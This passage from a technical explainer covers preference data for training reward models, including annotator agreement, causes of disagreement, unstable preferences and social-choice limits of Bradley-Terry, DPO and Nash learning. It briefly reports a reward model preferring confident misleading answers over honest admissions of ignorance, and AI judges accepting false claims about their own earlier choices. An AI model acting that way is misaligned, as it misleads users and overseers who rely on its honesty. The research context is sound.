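- People are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best selector then matches 46% + 27% = 73%.

The limit for most datasets will be somewhere in between. For the research reports, it is between 71.4% and about 83%. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models that predicted the choices of their training annotators 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those annotators agreed with each other. The limit for their data could be as high as 84%, so a more accurate model may have been possible.

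Models sometimes agree with people more often than people agree with each other. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded, while experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. Training on many people's choices can average out individual quirks.

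The limit is higher still if the test label is a majority vote. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing persuasive arguments agreed with each other 56% of the time, but an AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns against concluding from such results that an AI judge is better than the annotators, because averaging the human labels removes some individual variation. A fair comparison would test a person against the same majority, excluding that person's own vote.

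Errors in the test labels make differences between selectors look smaller than they are. If each comparison has one correct answer and 84% of the labels match it, a perfect selector scores 84%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 77%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 70%. This again assumes that the selector's errors are independent of the annotators'. A selector that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes can score above 84%, and its score can rise as its true accuracy falls.

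The limit applies to how well a model predicts human choices, not to how often it picks the better answer. On a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues' reward model scored 86%, compared with a mean human score of 75%. But on three examples it confidently chose a thorough-sounding answer with misleading information over an honest admission of ignorance.

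Current reward models do much better on some subjects than others. *DualEval* (2026) tested one on Arena comparisons with a clear winner. The model predicted the human choice 87.5% of the time for mathematics, 73.9% for programming and 74.2% for general prompts. Without repeated votes on the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the voters.

### Comparing, rating and forced choices

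Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree on them more than on ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this expectation with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response or said neither was better. Two students judged each pair in both formats.

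| | From ratings | From comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparisons had no clear advantage over ratings. Only about a quarter of the most contested items in one format were also contested in the other. A student's ratings and choices indicated the same preference only 60% of the time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that rating and comparing may measure different things. The experiment can't establish this, because no annotator repeated a judgment in the same format. If people change their minds about a third of the time when they repeat a comparison, as they did in the ChatGPT study, inconsistency could explain much of the difference between ratings and comparisons.

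Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found a clearer advantage for comparisons, though for paintings rather than text. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured how closely the rankings matched on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each painting took part in about 24 comparisons per expert for each quality judged, which averages out errors in individual comparisons. The advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgements. They still needed ratings to put the rankings on a common scale.

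For HelpSteer2, raw agreement was about the same for helpfulness ratings and preferences. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for the ratings, and the figure for preferences was 0.489. But comparisons captured finer differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

HelpSteer2's annotators could not call a tie, though they could reject a pair if neither response was valid. The developers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look more closely. This must have worked to some extent, but a forced choice also records a guess in the same way as a real preference. When *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* allowed "about the same", annotators used it in 22% of their judgements. Agreement in that study was higher when ties were left out, but this doesn't show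 how forced choices would affect agreement, because leaving out ties also removes the hardest pairs.

The wording of the question can affect agreement as much as the answer format does. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, 69.00% when asked only about helpfulness, and 66.53% when asked only about safety. With separate questions, the developer rather than the annotator has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

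### Users as annotators

Another option is to ask the people who wrote the prompts, as ChatGPT does when it occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Outside annotators have to guess what the user wanted, and can guess badly. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outside annotators labelled the emotions in people's posts, and their agreement with the writers' own labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. An outsider choosing between responses for someone else faces a similar problem.

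The drawback is that users have no obligation to read both responses, and a developer can't easily slip in test questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from models of different strength. If careful users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

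With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it only 55%. After enough choices, the developer can estimate each user's attentiveness and drop the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. Dropping the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless users both picked each side half the time.

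The simulated users all had the same preferences, unlike real users. The filter could not distinguish someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers from someone who clicks at random, so it would remove both.

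## What lies behind disagreement

Suppose three of four annotators choose the longer of two answers and the fourth chooses the shorter. The fourth may have misread the longer answer, or may have read both carefully and prefer short answers. Or they may have had no real preference and picked one because the task required a choice. The recorded data is the same in all three cases, but a developer should treat each case differently.

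A mistake is a choice that the annotator would take back after a careful second look or on learning a relevant fact. Annotators would stand by a choice that reflects their taste or interpretation. An annotator with no settled preference could as easily have chosen the other response on another day, or if asked a slightly different question.

| What lies behind the vote | If the annotator judges the pair again | What it calls for |
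|---|---|---|
| A mistake | Often a different answer | More votes, a checked answer or clearer instructions |
| A difference of taste or interpretation | The same answer | Keeping the minority's votes, or rewriting the question if people read it differently |
| No settled preference | Either answer | Recording a tie, giving the vote less weight or asking a better question |

When people disagree because some of them made a mistake, collecting more votes usually corrects the result. When their tastes differ, more votes only give a more precise estimate of the size of the minority. When people are undecided, the votes approach an even split or reflect how strongly some irrelevant detail swayed the choice.

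### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same annotators a question twice distinguishes some of these cases. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators choose A. If they all have fixed tastes, they all give the same answer the second time. If they all prefer A but choose B by mistake 27% of the time, each person gives the same answer twice only 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, of the time. But the figure would also be 61% if nobody had a settled preference and some trivial cue, such as A's position on the screen, made each person 73% likely to pick it. To tell mistakes from unsettled preferences, a researcher must either check the choices against a known correct answer or show annotators their conflicting choices and ask which one they stand by.

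The ten participants who repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave the same answer 68% of the time. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested AI models only on the "much better" ones. If every participant had a usual choice on each pair and departed from it equally often, 68% consistency would mean that each answer matched the usual choice 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then agree only 68% of the time, and many studies report agreement in that range between different annotators. Ten people are too few to be sure, but people's inconsistency with themselves could account for much of what looks like disagreement between them.

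Even qualified evaluators can be inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the consistency of qualified human evaluators, mixing in other questions so that nobody judged two pairs from the same question in a row. When the responses were complex and of high quality, the evaluators struggled to keep their preferences consistent, or even transitive. A single person can therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can fit.

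### Why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues searched the responses themselves for causes of disagreement, using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref's 189 annotators could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators, all in the United States, rated each response instead, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also recovered the high-disagreement pairs that HelpSteer2's developers had left out of the original release.

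A pair of responses counts as diverging here if annotators disagreed and at least one had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs were diverging, and in MultiPref, 39% were. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in HelpSteer2 and 15% of all pairs in MultiPref.

These shares alone don't show that people's tastes differ, because mistakes also produce disagreement. If four annotators each make an independent mistake on one pair in six, at least one will dissent from the others on about half of all pairs. The evidence that tastes differ comes from the content of the responses. Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement after reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes for another 50 pairs from each, with moderate agreement (a kappa just under 0.6). They could assign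 several causes to one pair.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two hot pots as numbered points or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one or act like one? | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
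| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Designing a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
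| Errors in a response | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier work found that annotators favour long responses on average, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. The table also shows that the causes depend heavily on the prompts, since refusals caused a good deal of disagreement in MultiPref and almost none in HelpSteer2.

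Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their examples make this plausible, especially for unclear requests, where both responses can be right under different readings. But they inferred the causes from the texts and did not test whether each annotator would make the same choice again. Someone with no fixed view on length might choose the long necklace answer today and the short one tomorrow, and the table would still list length as the cause. Even the last row is ambiguous, because an annotator who preferred a response with an error may have missed the error or noticed it and thought it unimportant.

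### Reward models on contested pairs

A reward model that represents split opinion should predict preferences closer to even on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each held-out pair, they recorded the probability the model gave to the response it scored higher. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority votes averaged 78.6% on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice and 79.8% on diverging pairs. It averaged about 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Its predictions therefore partly reflected which responses were equally good, but not which ones would divide people.

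This result is less surprising for models trained on majority labels, because that training treats a vote of three to one exactly like a vote of four to none. But Zhang and colleagues also trained on every individual vote and found much the same problem. They used small gaps in reward to identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences, and measured how often a random contested pair had a smaller gap than a random uncontested one. Guessing would score 50%. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes scored 46%, and the one trained on every vote scored 44%. Two large public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 49% and 40%.

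One likely reason is that a feature can be both popular and divisive. If most people like detailed answers but a sizeable minority dislike them, a large difference in detail between two responses widens the reward gap and also makes disagreement more likely. A single score for each response can't represent these effects separately.

Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each response two numbers: an average reward μ and a spread σ. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve with

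average = μ(A) − μ(B), and variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B).

The correlation ρ accounts for the same person's tendency to judge similar responses similarly. The researchers estimated it during training from the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and spreads so that the predicted shares of these labels match the annotators' actual ones.

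For example, suppose A leads B by 1 point on average. The table gives the predicted labels if the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 or 3.

| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 43% |
| A slightly better | 68% | 13% |
| Tie | 16% | 13% |
| B slightly better | under 1% | 11% |
| B significantly better | under 1% | 20% |

An ordinary reward model that learned only the average gap would treat these two pairs alike, even though nearly everyone mildly prefers A or sees no difference in the first, while a fifth of annotators strongly prefer B in the second.

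The new model predicted individual choices on MultiPref as accurately as the ordinary models, at about 66%. Its success at identifying contested pairs rose to 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2 ratings reached 65%, but was slightly less accurate at predicting choices. These results are clearly better than guessing, but a developer who used the scores to remove contested pairs would still miss many and discard many ordinary ones. A large spread also indicates only that labels will vary, not why. A response that confuses annotators could have as large a spread as one that divides them by taste.

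Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 variant to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores models' responses to real requests. On 21 of the 50 prompts that seemed most divisive, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. On another six, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost on five of them. Developers who train a model to ask for clarification would therefore lose points for a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues propose removing such prompts from tests of general ability.

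### Answers without a settled preference

People will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to political questions had little relation to their earlier answers to the same questions. He called such answers non-attitudes. Later researchers attributed them to people's wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that adding a "don't know" option could change the results a great deal. In a comparison task without a tie option, annotators must likewise choose one item even when they have no preference.

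Psychologists found a related problem in choices that people do think about. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. People often chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Slovic later described people as constructing their preferences during the task, from whichever considerations the question brings to mind, instead of retrieving them from memory. The graduate students whose ratings and choices indicated the same preference only 60% of the time may have done something similar.

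Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these findings to preference data. They argue that developers should find out whether a response reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- In a non-attitude, the annotator has no preference and answers only to complete the task. They recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight.
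- In a constructed preference, the annotator forms a judgement on the spot, and a different wording or context could produce another. It carries some information, but they recommend improving the question and interpreting the answer with caution.
- In a measurement artifact, the annotator has misunderstood the scale or not read the text. The remedy is a better task or better screening.
- In a genuine preference, the annotator has a real attitude, even if it is not fully formed. It is suitable for training, including with methods that represent several points of view.

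In the first two kinds, annotators have no settled preference, and most artifacts are mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues add another problem. When asked which response is more helpful, one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Repeating the question wouldn't detect this, because each annotator could answer consistently. Personalizing a reward model to these annotators would treat them as having different values when they may only have answered different questions. Interviews, or statistical tests of whether an item works the same way in different groups, could reveal the difference.

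Unsettled preferences do little harm to a Bradley–Terry reward if people choose at random, because an even split implies a reward gap of zero, which is correct when nobody prefers either response. They do more harm if something irrelevant decides the choice. If undecided annotators tend to pick the response with more confident wording, the reward model learns to score confident wording higher. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, but not if the choice depends on surface wording or presentation order.

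### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets of ratings. One of them, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and 136 of these pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the 136 had identical responses, and 44 of those also had the same prompt and model. The researchers read and classified these 44 pairs.

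| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but not fully formed | 1 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

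The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases, but the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figure does not show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. The classification is also partly circular. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and the like counted as non-attitudes, but the researchers defined a non-attitude partly by the absence of any plausible reason for a preference. They acknowledge that their coding was interpretive and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

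For their rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which was built to study disagreement about harm. In that dataset, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except in wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, one person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

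| Equivalent pair | Average ratings | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, yet annotators scored the milder prompt at least 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. One annotator scored a request for a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompts were worse, and seven pairs are a small sample for drawing conclusions about wording.

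Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings differently. They found that people with more experience of abuse online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal people tended to rate them as less harmful. These patterns would not arise if disagreement were only random. But the annotators' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when interactions between traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues also found that adapting AI safety models to individual annotators improved predictions of their ratings, which requires each person to rate somewhat consistently. That consistency could reflect values, or only a habit of using the high or low end of the scale.

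### The effect on majority decisions

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels of all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half differed from the full group on 11 prompts. These add up to 28 prompts, or almost 19%, so the published figure may compare the two halves with each other. If so, removing the less consistent half changes the verdict on about 11% of prompts, not 18.6%.

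The definition of consistency also matters here. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied among random sets of prompts that person had rated. The ratings of someone who carefully separates mild prompts about privacy from serious ones would vary more within the theme than those of someone who rates them all as harmful, and the dataset includes many such gradations by design. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent annotators are too permissive, but some of those annotators may only have distinguished more carefully between mild and serious prompts.

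They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model. Their results show that filtering reduces noise but also changes the panel's standards, so a developer who filters by consistency is also deciding whose judgements the reward model learns from.

### From ratings to comparisons

Both tests used ratings, and PluriHarms asked how harmful prompts were, not which response was better. Unstable ratings don't necessarily mean unstable comparisons, since the person who scored the neutral answer about Kanye at 87 and then 54 might have preferred it to a rude answer both times. But comparisons can also be unstable when the responses are close.

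*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested comparisons directly, using a method called choice blindness. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

One participant chose an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they remembered some of it. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swap, often only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed it but not thought it worth objecting to.

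The experiment shows that an annotator's explanation can be poor evidence of why, or even whether, they preferred a response, but it doesn't show that the original choices were random. A person can have a good reason for choosing an answer and forget a minute later which one they chose, especially if the subject doesn't interest them. Repeating the comparisons would have been a better test of whether the preferences were stable.

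AI judges don't reliably avoid this problem. Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 1.5% of the false statements with that reasoning present and 51.7% without it.

### Inattention or unsettled preferences

Inattentive annotators could explain all these results more simply than a theory of constructed preferences. If inattention is the cause, stricter screening and clearer tasks would remove most of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. They also argue that random disengagement can't explain all of the inconsistency, because it varies with the wording and the type of content.

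The PluriHarms figures support part of this reply. Two random ratings on a 100-point scale differ by more than 30 points about half the time. If random clicking explained all the large differences on the Goldman Sachs pair, about 10% of annotators would have been clicking at random. Their clicks would explain only about 5 percentage points of the 22–24% rate of large differences on the other two pairs. But skimming, a different kind of inattention, could produce differences that depend on wording, because someone who skims may notice the word "alarms" in one prompt and miss the equivalent phrase in the other.

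The reply is weaker for the greetings in PRISM. People are likely to take less care over "Hello" than over a question about slavery, so inattention would also produce a link with content type. For greetings, the cause makes little practical difference, since the score is poor training data whether the person had no preference or wasn't paying attention. The cause matters more for contested subjects, because a developer who blames inattention will replace the annotators. If the annotators have no settled view, new ones will give equally unstable answers until the question changes.

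Ghafouri and colleagues respond to another objection, that a statistical model could account for all of this by estimating the reliability of each annotator and each item. They agree that such models exist, but argue that a single reliability scale would mix up problems that need different remedies. For example, it might give less weight to both a careless vote and a sincere minority vote, although only the careless vote is an error.

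Checking for unstable answers costs relatively little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For five annotators with 2,000 items each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is only enough to identify very unreliable annotators. With 20 repeats, the measured consistency of an annotator whose true consistency is 68% would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The average MultiPref annotator judged about 225 pairs, so repeating 5% would provide only 11 repeats. Detecting sensitivity to wording would also require reworded versions of some items.

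### A hard case

The reactor prompts show how hard it can be to apply the three-way distinction. One prompt asked for steps to override the boron controls, raise reactivity quickly and ignore alarms. The other asked for a plan to maximize power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues call this difference a constructed preference, triggered by wording, because both prompts ask for dangerous instructions.

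The disagreement could also come from a mistake. "Maximize reactor power output" sounds like an ordinary engineering goal, and a person who doesn't know what automatic shutdown does might not see the danger. If an annotator changed their answer from 0 to 100 after an explanation, the first answer would have been a factual error, and the remedy would be expert annotators or a short note on reactor safety.

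Or the annotator may have deliberately interpreted the prompts differently. The first asks how to ignore alarms, which suggests sabotage, while the second could come from someone writing about plant design. If the annotator gave the same two scores a week later, and defended them with both prompts in view, the scores would reflect a settled judgement about apparent intent. The developer would then need to say whether annotators should rate the writer's intent or the danger of an answer.

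If the person instead gave 60 and 70 the next time and couldn't explain either set of scores, Ghafouri and colleagues would probably be right. Collecting more ratings from them would not help much. Showing the prompts side by side and asking a narrower question, such as whether a complete answer could help someone cause an accident, might produce a judgement stable enough to use.

The average rating was about 15 points lower for the second prompt, which rules out purely random scores but is compatible with skimming, ignorance of reactors or a shared view about intent. PluriHarms contains only one rating of each prompt from each person, so the developer would have to go back to the annotator to find out which explanation is right.

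## One reward fitted to people who differ

Annotators who read carefully and would stand by every choice will still disagree about some pairs, and a developer who trains one reward model on all their comparisons has to settle those disagreements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its share of wins against the other options.

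### Why the fit ranks by Borda count

At the closest fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If annotators compare every pair equally often, this means that for every response A,

sum over other responses B of σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = sum over B of (share of people who prefer A to B).

The left side is larger for responses with higher scores. The right side is the Borda count times a constant. So the scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count, though their values differ.

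The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a penalty on large scores, so that a finite best fit exists even if one response always wins. They don't assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The result covers any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had.

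### Large groups and strong preferences

With only two responses, the Borda winner is the one that wins most comparisons, but it may not have the higher average value. Suppose 60% of users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. If each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the winner depends on the sharpness β, which measures how reliably people pick the response they value more.

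| Sharpness β | Larger group choosing A | Smaller group choosing B | Comparisons B wins | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 58% | B |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 62% | B |
| 20 | 88% | 100% | 47% | A |
| 50 | 99% | 100% | 40% | A |

At low sharpness, the larger group splits almost evenly because its members hardly care, so the smaller group's strong preference decides the result. Above a sharpness of about 16, the larger group picks A so reliably that it outvotes the smaller group, even though its preference is mild. When people choose more decisively, their choices therefore reveal less about how strongly they feel. A developer who recruits more careful annotators could get cleaner data but a reward that serves users worse on average.

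Adding a third response, C, can change the winner again, even if nobody changes their mind about A and B. Suppose the larger group values C at 0.4, the smaller group values it at 0.5, and everyone always picks the response they value more. A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so B ranks first with an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for A.

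Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this behaviour by showing that, when people always pick what they value more, a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. The larger group ranks A one place above B, while the smaller group ranks it two places below, so the smaller group's preference counts for more. The Borda count thus measures the strength of a preference between two responses by how many others lie between them, which depends on which responses the developer included.

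It also gives people a reason to misreport. If the larger group pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would rank first again. Paid annotators may have little to gain from this, but an organized group of users could try it. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed a method that limits the incentive by taking a median of separately fitted estimates.

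Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average value rank responses in the same order if people's departures from the average are independent and equally spread for every response, under a mild condition on their distribution. The guarantee does not hold when one response divides people more than another. Their example is an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer other content to information about grants for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less, and the few who need them lose a lot.

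Provably, no method can always recover how options rank by average value across people from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. This doesn't mean that average value is always the right target, since an average can favor the people with the most extreme preferences, and serving them could be dangerous.

### The choice of pairs

Real datasets don't contain every pair equally often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also ranks responses by Borda count, but gives more weight to opponents that are common in the data. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of equal size value three responses as follows.

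| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a sharpness of 1, A and B split their comparisons almost evenly, but A beats C 57% of the time and B beats C only 52%. B ranks first if C makes up 2% of the responses in the data, but A ranks first if C makes up 4%. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't correct this dependence on C's share.

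Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the answers of political groups to estimate each group's rewards. Changing how often each answer option appeared in simulated comparisons could change the ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. The effect can therefore arise from ordinary differences of opinion. The options were survey answers, not AI responses, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in preference datasets.

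The Borda count can also favour a response that few people want. In another of their examples, one group strongly favours long summaries, a second strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value (1, compared with 1.33 for the others), but they win 50.3% of their comparisons against each of the other two lengths.

### The cost in average value

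Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a training method can lose. For a given population of users, they calculate

(highest average value that any policy could achieve) / (average value of the policy that the method produces).

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any population, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best policy. The analysis assumes that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same sharpness β. In the example with A and B, a sharpness of 50 leads the developer to choose A, and the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

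If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.1 for a sharpness of 1, 2.5 for 5, and 25 for 50. Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with a sharpness of 5 shows. Suppose about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The first group nearly always chooses the special response, and the second chooses it slightly less than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every pair splits 50–50. The special response is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other on average, but the data don't show which response it is, so a developer could find it only by luck.

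Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies when each user gives several comparisons, which could in principle reveal that some people always choose the same response. The result holds for any method that avoids responses that lose to every other response by a majority. This includes both methods in the next table, which gives approximate distortions when β is large.

| Method | Free choice of response | Policy must stay near its starting model | Correlated pairs |
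|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model or DPO | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β | No upper limit |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 | β/2 |

The exponential loss arises when the responses common in the data differ from those the starting model usually writes. With a sharpness of 10, suppose 2 people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. If C is 100,000 times as common in the data as A or B, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. A beats C in 2.2 of 10,000 comparisons and B in 2.5, mostly because of the few people who prefer B, so B gets the higher score. This does no harm if the policy is free to write C. But if the starting model almost never writes C and the policy has to stay close to it, training shifts the policy from A to B, whose average value is 1/500 of A's.

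Such populations are extreme, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. The comparisons are less likely to match the starting model when developers reuse a public dataset of other models' responses. Developers also often pair a response with an edited version of itself, which makes the two responses correlated.

The same analysis applies to Arena's rankings, which come from a Bradley–Terry fit to the votes of very different users. Gölz and colleagues warn that the chatbot ranked first may not be the most useful on average. They add that Arena could make this problem worse by showing new and highly ranked models more often.

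### Training as a game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a reward. They train a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. They then set up a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response. Training looks for

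the policy π that maximizes (the lowest win rate of π against any policy π′).

When both players use such a policy, the game is in a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can gain by switching policies. The two players have the same options, so this policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In practice, Munos and colleagues train the current policy against a mixture of itself and the starting model, so they don't have to store every earlier version.

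This explains the lower distortion. One of the rivals is the policy with the highest average value, and a policy that wins at least half its contests against that rival can't be too far behind it in value. If both players must stay near the starting model, the same argument holds for the best policy within that limit. The mix of pairs in the data also matters less, because the preference model estimates each pair's win rate separately, though it still has to generalize to pairs nobody compared.

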